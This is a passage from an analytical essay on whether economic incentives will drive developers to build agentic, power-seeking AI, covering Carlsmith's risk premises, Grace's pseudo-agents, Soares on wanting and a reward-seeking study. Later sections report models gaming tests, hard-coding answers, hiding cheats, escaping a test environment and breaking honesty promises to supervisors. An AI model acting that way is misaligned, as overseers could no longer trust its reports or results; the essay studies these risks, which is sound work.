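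Barak disagrees about where the intelligence comes from. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing power behind a system like GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, with only a light adapter on top to turn it into a chatbot. He also gave a reason to expect this to continue. Training a large model might take 3.6 trillion small adjustments. If a system had to take an action and wait for a reward before each adjustment, training would take about 114,000 years at one action per second. Fixed text is available all at once, so prediction turns computing power into ability far more efficiently.

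The 99.9% figure no longer holds. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a full account of the computing power used for one family of models, reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million hours of processor time. That was 17% of the total, not counting the computing power used to generate training data in advance. The share is likely to rise, partly because developers increasingly train models to use tools and carry out long sequences of actions. Waiting is also less of a problem than Barak's argument implies. A program can run its own tests in seconds, and a developer can run a million copies in parallel, which would cut those 114,000 years to about six weeks.

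The share of computing power a stage of training uses is a poor guide to how much ability it adds. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on the same underlying predictor, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came only from further training, above all reinforcement learning. The shared predictor fits Barak's picture of a forklift, but the gains came from the kind of training that Gwern said would matter. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift across the industry after years of progress from scaling up prediction. The shift may not last, since SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has fixed its problems with training larger predictors.

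Barak has a fair answer to the strong form of Gwern's second argument, that a system without agency must be much less intelligent. Predictors became very capable before anyone trained them to act, and they still supply most of what an agent knows. His answer is less convincing against the weaker claim that training by trial and reward adds something valuable that prediction alone does not.

Barak notes that if many agents rent their intelligence from the same predictor, a world of many competing agents becomes more likely than one dominated by a single agent, though it might not be any safer. The company that owns the predictor can also decide who uses it. But if nearly all the expense goes into the predictor, turning it into an agent is cheap. A developer that has paid for the predictor gives up a large market by refusing to take that step, and unless it also restricts what its customers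 may do, one of them can take it instead. One reader made this point in reply to Barak's post, citing AutoGPT, a program that gives a GPT model a goal and then repeatedly prompts it for the next action. Tallinn had described very nearly the same main loop twelve years earlier.

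## The incentive premise in reports on power-seeking AI

If a developer can cheaply turn a predictor into an agent that customers will pay for, somebody will probably do it. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe should include an estimate of how likely this is and how much the conclusion depends on it. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to provide both in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the case for AI risk into six premises about the years up to 2070 and assigned a probability to each. The second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build powerful agents.

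### What Carlsmith means by an agent

Carlsmith calls the systems he worries about APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has to meet three conditions:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, at an advanced level, bring significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
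- Agentic planning: it pursues objectives by making plans and carrying them out, and it bases those plans on models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

The first condition is deliberately weaker than AGI or superintelligence. A system would meet it by outperforming the best humans at a few such tasks, and many smaller systems working together can count as one system.

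AlphaGo meets the planning condition because it looks ahead using a model of the game, and Carlsmith thinks that various self-driving cars meet it too. A thermostat, a forest fire and a robot that twitches at random do not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not meet it either, unless it chose those words to further some objective. AlphaGo fails the third condition, strategic awareness, because it models only the game. As a rough test of this condition, Carlsmith asks whether a system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. The system must also use that knowledge when it plans.

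Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a utility maximiser, so it doesn't depend on the coherence argument. A system's objectives can be short-term or change with circumstances, and it may have none until someone gives it a task.

Carlsmith's definition of an APS system also does not match the distinction between tools and agents. A system that can only answer questions may still count as an agentic planner if it plans how to reach its answers, so a firm that sells only advice could have built an APS system. Another firm could sell agents that are not APS systems, because they do not outperform the best humans at any important task or because they understand little about power. Sales of agents are therefore some evidence for his premise, but do not establish it.

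### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's original figures are below. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
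| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in all | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The probability that all six are true is therefore

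0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate premises. He had never claimed much precision. When he put low and high estimates into the same sum, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

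The incentive premise has little power to raise this total. The other five probabilities multiply to about 0.064, so if *p* is the probability of strong incentives, then

total = 0.064 × *p*.

The total is 6.4% if *p* is 100% and 3.2% if *p* is 50%. Someone who became certain that developers will have strong incentives would add only 1.3 percentage points to Carlsmith's original estimate. Becoming certain of premise 3, about the difficulty of building safe systems, would add 7.7 points and bring the total to 12.8%.

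The premise matters more to a sceptic, because setting *p* to zero reduces the total to zero, while setting it to one raises the total by a quarter. Treating both of the first two premises as certain gives a total of 9.9%, which is close to Carlsmith's revised figure, though he didn't give this as the reason for the revision.

These calculations change the probability of one premise and hold the others fixed, but evidence about incentives would often change the probability of later premises too. If customers turn out to pay most for agents that run for months without supervision, that supports premise 2, but it also makes premise 4 more likely, because such agents have more opportunity to do damage. If customers pay only for agents that finish within an hour, premise 2 may still be true, but premise 4 becomes less likely.

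Carlsmith's appendix contains a shorter argument that leaves incentives out. He assigns 65% to premise 1, 35% to premise 3, and 20% to the rest, for a product of 4.6%, which he again rounds to 5%. He lowered premise 3 from 40% because, without strong incentives, a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. The shorter argument covers every case that the longer one does, plus cases in which someone builds an APS system without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity. Its total should therefore be at least as high, but it is half a percentage point lower. This difference is only rounding, but it is nearly half as large as the effect of raising the incentive premise to 100%.

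### Useful, cheap or accidental

Carlsmith gives three grounds for the incentive premise and puts the most weight on usefulness. Planning with a model of the world is a very general way to get a particular result, especially in an unfamiliar setting with little room for trial and error. People plan this way when they bring a product to market or run an experiment, and when they do smaller jobs within those projects, such as managing the budget. Strategic awareness is useful for similar reasons. A system advising on a merger needs to understand who has power in each company and how they might use it. Drawing partly on Gwern's essay, Carlsmith adds that planning could help even a system that only makes predictions.

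His second reason is that building a planner may be the cheapest way to automate a task, even if the task doesn't require one. Most useful tasks probably have little training data, so the best approach may be to build a system that can learn new tasks quickly. Developers might do this by training planners in simulated worlds alongside other agents, then adapting them to particular jobs. Strategic awareness may also be hard to leave out, because developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, from which a system is likely to learn about its own situation.

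The third ground is that agency may appear as a byproduct. A system trained to do something that doesn't look like agency, such as predicting text, might develop internal planning because planning improves its predictions. The developer might not be able to tell that it had. Several simpler systems might also interact to form an agent that nobody designed. This ground partly depends on the first, since training is more likely to produce planning if planning is useful.

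Carlsmith counts all three as "incentives", and gives an example about tables. If people will pay a lot for tables, and the only or cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay as much or more for fire-resistant ones.

This broad usage does no harm when predicting whether APS systems will exist, because a flammable table burns whether or not the customer wanted a flammable one. It is more awkward in an economic argument, where "incentive" suggests that somebody wants agents. On the second ground, people want only the work that the agents do, and on the third, they may not even know that an agent exists. The table example fits the second ground well, since a carpenter knows that wood burns and uses it because the alternatives cost more. It doesn't fit the third. A carpenter who unknowingly bought timber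 soaked in paraffin had an incentive to make tables, but it would be odd to say that he had an incentive to make flammable ones.

So the definition does allow unintended agency to be counted as demand. This matters in practice because different evidence bears on each of the three grounds, and they call for different remedies. Customers no longer buying agents would be evidence against usefulness but not against accidental agency. If someone invented an equally cheap way to do the same work without planning, the second kind of incentive would disappear, just as cheap fireproof wood would end the trade in flammable tables. That invention would not address planning that arises unnoticed, which developers would need some way to detect.

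The ambiguity has a limited effect on Carlsmith's own estimate, because his 80% comes mainly from usefulness. He writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems were not uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want done. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for comparing his figure with other people's. Two people might both give the premise 95%, one because accidental agency seems almost inevitable and the other because companies are desperate for automated staff.

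### Carlsmith's doubts

The remaining 20% covers the possibility that planning combined with strategic awareness turns out not to be very useful. Many valuable tasks, such as translating, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond, don't seem to need either. Perhaps most of the work that gives people power doesn't need them either. Specialisation also has advantages, as it does among factory workers, and a specialised system has less need for a broad picture of the world.

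Carlsmith also lists some weaker considerations. The AI systems of 2021 lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which might be evidence of what the economy will need. Fear of APS systems might shift funding to alternatives. Some developers might also avoid building systems that plan if those systems could deserve moral concern.

Carlsmith's most general doubt is about the reasoning that makes the premise seem obvious. People see that humans use some capacity to do a task, and infer that an AI system will need the same capacity. His impression is that such claims have a poor record. Writing complex code or playing the video game *StarCraft* might have seemed to require high-level planning, but it was unclear whether the systems that did these things in 2021 were planning at all. A self-driving car might have seemed to need a broad understanding of its surroundings, but the cars had little.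 Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, which looks like planning, but it is unclear how much they plan.

This doubt has held up better for individual skills than for whole jobs. Language models learned to write code by prediction alone, but developers who wanted them to complete long programming tasks then also trained them to take actions.

Carlsmith expects systems without planning or strategic awareness to play a large part in the economy whatever happens. The premise would be false only if nearly all systems in use were of this kind. Specialised systems count against it only if they don't plan even in combination, because a group that plans only as a whole, like the automated chief executive in one of his examples, still counts as an APS system.

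Some critics think that 20% is far too much doubt. In online discussion of the report, they argue that similar objections could have been raised to cars, or to any other technology that later became widespread. In 1950, for example, someone might have argued that armed forces would not need portable computers, because a central machine could do the calculations and send out the results. The comparison gives some reason not to treat a list of possible alternatives as strong evidence against the premise. But it uses only technologies that are known to have succeeded, and Carlsmith already considered the premise 80% likely. To show that 80% was too low, critics would need to look at a fair sample of technologies that seemed obviously useful in advance, including those that were never widely adopted.

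### What reviewers and forecasters thought

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on the report and to estimate the probability of each premise. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* told them that short answers were fine. Twelve of the reviews are public. They came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad, David Wallace and two anonymous reviewers. Soares gave no separate figure for incentives. The other eleven gave these:

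| Probability of strong incentives | Reviewer | Overall probability of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Kokotajlo | 65% |
| 90% | Lifland | 30% |
| 80% | Tarsney | 3.5% |
| 80% | Wallace | 2% |
| 80% | Aschenbrenner | 0.5% |
| 80% | Garfinkel | 0.4% |
| 65% | Levinstein | 12% |
| 50% | Nanda | 9% |
| 50% | Anonymous software engineer | 2% |
| 50% | Anonymous computer scientist | Below 0.001% |
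| 20% | Thorstad | 0.00002% |

The median probability for the incentive premise is 80%, the same as Carlsmith's. Differences over this premise explain very little of the reviewers' disagreement about the overall risk. Four reviewers gave the premise the same probability as Carlsmith, yet their estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of almost nine. Levinstein and Nanda gave it a lower probability than those four did, but still thought catastrophe more likely. Even if Thorstad, by far the most sceptical about this premise, had accepted it completely, his estimate of the overall risk would have been only about one in a million, because he gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%.

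When the reviewers' main objections concern this premise, they are mostly about what it means. Garfinkel wanted more clarity about the role of planning in the argument and about what difference modular systems would make. Thorstad asked for a clearer account of agentic planning and of how much strategic awareness a system needs. The anonymous computer scientist was hesitant about the definition of APS systems. Lifland also wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, but gave the premise 90%. A reviewer who gave a low probability might therefore think that companies won't want agents, or that they will want agents that don't quite fit Carlsmith's definition. For example, if the world were full of agents that had only a vague idea of how power works, the premise would be false even though companies had incentives to build agents.

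Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the premises to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Working alone in September 2022, they gave the incentive premise probabilities from 20% to 100%, with a median of 85%. They then discussed their answers with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and the median of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023 was 90%. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith compares the results with his own estimates. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. For example, they gave 5% to the premise that power-seeking would go on to disempower humanity, compared with his 40%. Their overall estimate of catastrophe was 1%.

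Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the probability they gave directly. Part of the gap may come from the method, since a product of medians is usually not the median of the products. People may also rate the later premises too low because they find it hard to fully imagine that all the earlier ones have come true. This is a reason to be careful with any single factor in the chain, including the 80% for incentives.

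Carlsmith changed his overall estimate only a little in response. The written arguments had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. Their answer on the incentive premise is still useful as a check against selection bias. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and one might suspect that such people find every step of the argument too plausible. The superforecasters thought the argument as a whole was very probably wrong, but they found strong incentives more likely than he did.

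### How later work states the premise

Later writers have often stated the premise in a few sentences and then moved on to what agents would do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, starts with the reason the premise is needed, which is that it is "not at all obvious" that a system with enough cognitive ability must be an agent. But Tarsney thinks we will probably *choose* to create increasingly agentic systems. A language model is not much of an agent by itself, but a developer can turn it into an agent with a loop like the one Tallinn described. Such systems could replace human labour and might eventually do many jobs better than people, which would make them enormously valuable.

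This is narrower than Carlsmith's premise, which also covers agents created by accident. It also makes the evidence easier to identify, since one can look at whether employers pay for systems that replace workers. Tarsney is sceptical of coherence arguments and doesn't use them to show that agents will exist. But the formal part of the paper, on whether agents would seek power, assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which Tarsney calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". The prospect of replacing human labour does not justify that assumption, because employers pay people who are nothing like utility maximisers and would presumably pay for software that worked as well. Tarsney's results may therefore apply only roughly to the agents developers choose to build.

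*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the move from tools to agents to "inexorable economic incentives rather than deliberate choice", arguing that complex real-world tasks fundamentally require autonomous optimisation. This brings back the inevitability that the coherence argument was supposed to establish, but without a theorem to support it. Incentives affect what gets built only through people's decisions, and a company can turn down a profitable product, even if a competitor then sells it. Carlsmith also thought that claims of this kind about what complex tasks require had a poor record.

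*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) treats the incentive to create such systems as a matter of degree, which strengthens as people can delegate more tasks to them. On this view, the incentive should grow as AI becomes more capable. Carlsmith's premise is only that incentives will be "strong" by 2070, so it doesn't distinguish a market in which agents do a tenth of all office work from one in which they do nearly all of it.

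The most recent of these statements comes from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *From AGI to ASI*. Most of them were at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would be building the agents. The co-authors include Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, and Adam Bales, who had criticized the coherence argument in detail. They discuss how AI might develop from human-level AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. In a passage headed "Does AGI have to be 'agentic'?", they grant that high cognitive ability can in theory be separated from agency, so a system might answer questions at a superhuman level without pursuing goals of its own. But they write that the economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight "remains a significant driver toward autonomy". They conclude that AI "may not strictly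 require an agentic formulation to achieve superhuman performance", but that the systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous agents.

Genewein and colleagues accept Gwern's argument that waiting for people is a disadvantage, but not the stronger claim that a system must be an agent to be highly intelligent. Carlsmith asked whether there would be strong incentives to build agents, whereas they predict where most of the impact will come from. Their prediction is more relevant to the risk argument, because a large market in weak agents would matter much less if the most powerful systems only answered questions. They are well placed to judge the pressure to build agents, though they are also partly predicting what their own employer will do.

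A short passage on autonomy traces the pressure to the cost of human feedback, as Gwern does. It argues that as people correct an agent less often, the agent relies more on its internal objectives, which raises the risk that it will pursue instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, in ways that nobody intended. This would explain why agents that developers build to save money might also be dangerous. But less correction is not enough to produce that result. A payroll program can run uncorrected for years without ever trying to acquire anything. The risk depends on whether the agent has objectives that extend to situations its developers did not foresee, and on how far into the future those objectives reach.

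## How much agency the incentives favour

An agent can be well worth paying for without having such far-reaching objectives. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that people who make the case for AI risk may be using "goal-directed" in one sense when they explain why companies will build such systems and in another when they explain why the systems would be dangerous.

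Companies have a reason to want goal-directed systems because these systems can work out how to achieve an objective. Other software can do almost all of the mental work on a task, but a person still has to decide what would achieve the objective and ask the software for each piece. A shop owner who wants fewer late deliveries can ask a goal-directed system for that and leave the rest to it.

The argument for danger requires a stronger form of agency. A utility maximiser has a reason to control anything that affects its score, which for many utility functions means nearly everything. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. They could agree on red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they will compete for the energy. The shop owner's system would be dangerous in this way if it took *every* effective opportunity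 to reduce late deliveries, including seizing other people's vans. The owner's reason for buying the system doesn't imply that it would behave this way.

Companies will clearly pay for AI that is "goal-directed" in the sense that it can carry out an objective someone gives it, but somebody still has to show that such AI is dangerous. If "goal-directed" instead means "maximising a utility function", the danger is easier to show, but it is much less clear that anyone wants to buy such AI.

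### Pseudo-agents

Grace calls a machine that pushes towards goals without being a utility maximiser a pseudo-agent. Strictly speaking, all real agents, including people, are pseudo-agents, because exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can do. The important difference is therefore how close a system comes to it, which Grace illustrates with a thermostat that gains a better rule for adjusting the heat, then control of the windows. A system much closer to maximisation would seize every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, including paying for research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire. Grace doubts that these systems all lie on one scale, since a system's tendency to make itself more consistent may have little to do with how consistent it already is.

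Weak pseudo-agents make some outcome much more likely, but they don't search for new ways to bring it about or alter themselves to pursue it more reliably. Grace's example is a machine that could reliably tidy a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The machine never worked out how its movements lead to a tidy house, so it would not discover strange new ways to tidy, and it might be useless in a house with a different layout. It also has no reflex that leads it to think about improving itself.

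One reply to Grace in online discussion is that pseudo-agents would be only a first generation, because an AI that rewrites itself will continue until it reaches a design it has no reason to change, and that design will be coherent. Grace had already questioned whether fixing inconsistencies leads to coherence. Suppose a system ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it sets them equal. The ranking is still circular, because pears remain above apples and apples above bananas. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successful repairs. The reply also assumes that AI systems will redesign themselves. If companies design each new version, what they can sell will matter more than what an incoherent system would change about itself.

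A machine couldn't run a business on reflexes alone, however. It would need about a million rules to cover every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts, and about a trillion for 40, so it would have to work out most of its responses for itself. Grace allows for this by describing more sophisticated pseudo-agents, such as systems that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They make strategic plans and forecast the market, but they don't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers gave them the behaviour of someone trying to make Walmart profitable, and such a person wouldn't do that.

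Many human executives work hard for their company's profits but never seriously consider burning down a competitor's warehouse. It would be difficult to confirm that an AI executive had the same limits, because in an ordinary year an AI with those limits might make the same decisions as one that would break any rule for a large enough gain but had not yet found a gain that large.

### Unknown forces and an unknown bar

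Grace's second point would apply even if everyone agreed on what "goal-directed" means. Economic pressure, training and the pressure described in the coherence argument may all make AI systems more goal-directed, but only to a finite degree. Causing a disaster also takes some amount of goal-directedness, more than a rock has and perhaps less than a utility maximiser has. Researchers have measured neither the strength of these pressures nor the amount a disaster requires, and knowing that the pressures exist isn't enough to tell whether AI systems will become goal-directed enough to cause one.

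Grace describes what the world might look like if the economic push towards agency were too weak to be dangerous. Demand would mostly be for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Companies could easily build such systems, and training would never produce an agent unexpectedly. A few systems would be at least as agentic as people, but they would be a small part of the economy. Developers' enthusiasm for selling agents makes some of this look dated. Still, the sale of many agents shows only that there is a push, not that it is strong enough to be dangerous.

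### Why the market might stop halfway

Grace also argues that economic pressure can limit agency as well as increase it. A system closer to a utility maximiser takes over more of the planning, which customers like. But if such systems are hard to use without great destruction, they should also cause smaller problems, because customers can't say exactly what they want. A company would therefore prefer enough agency to achieve a lot of what its customers want, but not so much that the side effects cancel the benefit. As minor evidence, Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. The company's preferred level of agency would probably still be higher than is best for society, since some of the harm falls on other people.

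The following example is invented, and its numbers come from no real market. A developer chooses how much autonomy, *a*, to give its agent. At that level,

- revenue is 20*a* − *a*²,
- the developer's own expected loss from the agent's mistakes is *a*²,
- the expected harm to everyone else is 2*a*².

The developer's profit is therefore 20*a* − 2*a*². If revenue measures what the agent's work is worth, the benefit to society is 20*a* − 4*a*².

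| Autonomy | Revenue | Developer's loss | Profit | Harm to others | Benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 43.75 | 6.25 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | −200 |

Revenue is highest at an agency level of 10, profit at 5 and the benefit to society at 2.5. A developer that maximises profit therefore chooses half the agency that would bring in the most revenue, as Grace expects, but twice the level that is best for society. At 5, the harm to others is as large as the developer's profit.

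The result depends mainly on how quickly losses grow compared with revenue, and on who pays for them. If the developer's loss is *k* × *a*², profit peaks where 20 − 2(1 + *k*)*a* = 0, so the developer chooses

*a* = 10 / (1 + *k*).

Better alignment, meaning agents that act more as people intend, would make mistakes rarer or less damaging. If it halved both the developer's loss and the harm to others at every level of autonomy, the developer would raise autonomy from 5 to about 6.7. The harm to others would fall only from 50 to about 44, because the added autonomy would offset most of the improvement. If alignment work halved only the developer's own losses, for example by fixing the mistakes that customers complain about, autonomy would rise by the same amount and the harm to others would rise to about 89.

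Limited liability has a similar effect, because a company can go bankrupt instead of paying for all the damage it causes. Suppose this lets the developer escape half of its expected loss, which its creditors and customers then bear. It again chooses 6.7, and the harm to others more than doubles to about 111. The best level for society is still 2.5, since the total damage at each level hasn't changed. A law that made the developer pay for all the damage would lower its choice to 2.5.

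Other assumptions favour Grace's conclusion. One is that the developer knows its expected losses, when a real developer could easily underestimate the risk of a rare disaster. Another is that there is only one developer. If there were many, a firm with little to lose might have a *k* of 0.1 and choose an agency level of 9.1, and the economic argument needs only some developers to go that far. Better AI could also make autonomy more valuable. If revenue rose to 40*a* − *a*² and losses stayed the same, profit would peak at an agency level of 10 instead of 5, so a level that seems excessive today could be the most profitable one in a few years.

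Harm grows smoothly in the example, but the risk of losing control of an agent might appear suddenly at some level of autonomy. A developer who chooses level 5 would be well below that threshold if it is 8, but already past it if it is 4. Grace gives a good reason to doubt that companies will want as much agency as possible, but the level they do want could still be high enough to risk losing control.

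### Reliability on complex tasks

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022) suggest a different definition of a goal-directed system, as one that can reliably achieve objectives. Such a system doesn't have to be a utility maximiser. They argue that this ability becomes more dangerous as the objectives become more complex, because a system pursuing a complex objective may start to seek power as a means to it. Their definition links the economic incentive to the risk, since customers pay for reliability and, on this view, reliability is also the source of the danger.

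Drug development is a good answer to the idea that weak pseudo-agents will satisfy the market. Getting a new drug from the laboratory to the pharmacy takes years, and things go wrong that nobody could have listed in advance, such as a supplier closing or a trial failing for an unexpected reason. A system that reliably gets drugs to market has to find new ways around such problems, which a house-tidying machine made of reflexes cannot do.

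The economic argument is a weaker answer to the more sophisticated kind of pseudo-agent. Drug companies achieve complex objectives without taking over the world, partly because their staff don't consider every possible method. Suppose an AI system succeeds with 90% of drugs by legal means and could reach 95% by bribing inspectors. A customer who pays only for approved drugs gives the system a reason to offer bribes, unless the customer also checks how it got the approvals or could go to prison for the bribes. So the disagreement is about whether the last few percentage points of reliability require the system to ignore limits, and whether buyers would notice and object if it did.

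### An agent that plans for one day

An agent's danger also depends on how far ahead it plans. In Shah's example, an agent that plans only a day ahead and gets new instructions each morning has little reason to gather resources that won't be useful until next week, or to resist someone who intends to switch it off tomorrow. Grace makes the same point about a timed chess game. A player who cares most about winning that game should not spend the time earning money to invest in playing better.

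Shah warns that such an agent may still be unsafe. A fast system can do a lot in a day. If someone told it to raise as much money as possible by midnight, it could defraud thousands of people before then, even though it had no plans for the next day.

The daily limit also takes up customers' time. If a project takes 250 working days and someone spends an hour each morning instructing the agent, that adds up to 250 hours. An hour of instructions each week would add up to 50. Customers therefore have a reason to let the agent plan further ahead, much as Gwern says they have a reason to stop approving each step.

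Long projects create another problem, because the agent has to leave notes for the next day. If a person reads them and decides what to do next, the long-term goal is still the person's. But if the person just approves whatever the agent proposed, the agent may pursue a goal for months through its notes, even though it never plans beyond the current day.

Shah has also suggested limiting where an agent's goals come from. For example, an assistant might pursue a goal only because its user does, and switch as soon as the user switches. It would lack some of the usual reasons for protecting itself and its current goal. Developers might build such an assistant by training it to imitate people. A reader objected that an imitator can cope with new situations only by doing much the same reasoning as the goal-directed person it copies. Shah answered that an imitator could gather more evidence when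 it was unsure what the person would do. The system would have to track its uncertainty to do this, and Shah granted that the usual imitation methods would instead extrapolate, perhaps wrongly.

### Drives that nobody ordered

Grace's argument about the market concerns how much agency companies *want*, but they might get more. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and one of Carlsmith's reviewers, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that a system able to complete long and difficult tasks will tend to have wants. He uses "wants" in a behaviourist sense that makes no claim about feelings. A system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many different obstacles. Borrowing an example from Yudkowsky, Soares says that nobody would describe an ordinary blender as wanting to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled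 to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to.

Long tasks in the real world are full of surprises, so to succeed a system has to learn what the world is like, get past obstacles and return to its course. Training that rewards success on such tasks therefore rewards a tendency to keep steering towards something. Soares thinks this applies even to a system that only answers questions. If the questions are hard and varied enough, the system would probably have goals, and its main goal probably wouldn't be answering questions.

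Soares's argument is the best answer to Grace because it doesn't require anyone to want a dangerous agent. Carlsmith had allowed that planning might appear as a byproduct of training for something else. Soares gives a reason to expect persistence in particular, and more of it as customers ask for longer jobs. A developer might aim for the moderate agency in the invented example but be unable to train an agent that finishes the work without exceeding it.

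Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't make a system docile just by wanting it to be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to become more driven as training makes them more effective. They mention that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it hid some of these cheats in other files, though neither Anthropic nor its customers had asked for this.

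The examples show that training can produce persistence and cheating that nobody asked for. They don't show a goal that outlasts the task, since a program that cheats on a test may have no aim beyond passing it. Developers also have a strong incentive to remove this behaviour, because people who pay for working software are angry when it only appears to work. That incentive favours predictable systems, but it works best on cheating that customers catch and might leave better-hidden cheating in place.

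One objection to Soares's post was that its definition of wanting is too broad. Suppose someone repeatedly asks a language model how to achieve an outcome given the latest obstacles, and connects its answers to machines that carry them out. The combined system wants the outcome in Soares's sense, but the model pursues only what the prompt specifies. A defender of Soares replied that such a system would be very safe but would still count as wanting things, and that whether people could see and control those wants was a separate question. This is a fair defence of the post's title, but the danger depends on the question it leaves open. Another reader accepted the argument for tasks that involve reacting to surprises but doubted that it applied to design work, where outside events interfere less.

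A third critic predicted with 85% confidence that if AI could write novels as good as those in a typical bookstore by December 2025, models about as tool-like as GPT-4 would be able to do it. The critic thought that, in practice, most agency would come from the loops programmers put around a model. Someone replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about what counts as "tool-like", and that nobody yet knew how to measure that.

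### Models that act on what the grader rewards

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a model's work, and the model may learn to aim for the grader's approval instead of what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this drive reward-seeking and presents a way to measure it. It differs from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program that spun a boat in circles to earn points in a racing game. The program was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a grader and so could not have been reward-seeking. A model that decides not to cheat because the grader would probably catch it is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

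Such a model is hard to identify, because it behaves perfectly as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two motives by changing what models had learned about their graders. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite. The documents for the other copy reversed the two. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. For a style *f*, the basic measure is

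gap = *R*(grader for *f*, users against) − *R*(grader against *f*, users for),

where *R* is the share of solutions written in that style. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader, and a negative gap means that it follows the users.

The researchers didn't put the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might have recognised the test and acted accordingly, as GPT-5.5 did in one case. They also decided against using documents about only one party because, when they tried this, models inferred that the other parties shared its preferences. To check the final method, they trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three.

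They then tested copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later copies followed the grader more than earlier ones, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

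In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking its promise to be honest with its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | After documents in which the grader rewards completing the task | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

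The later copy was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. The fall to 9% matters more because it shows that the model could keep its promise, and that whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also found that training an open model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

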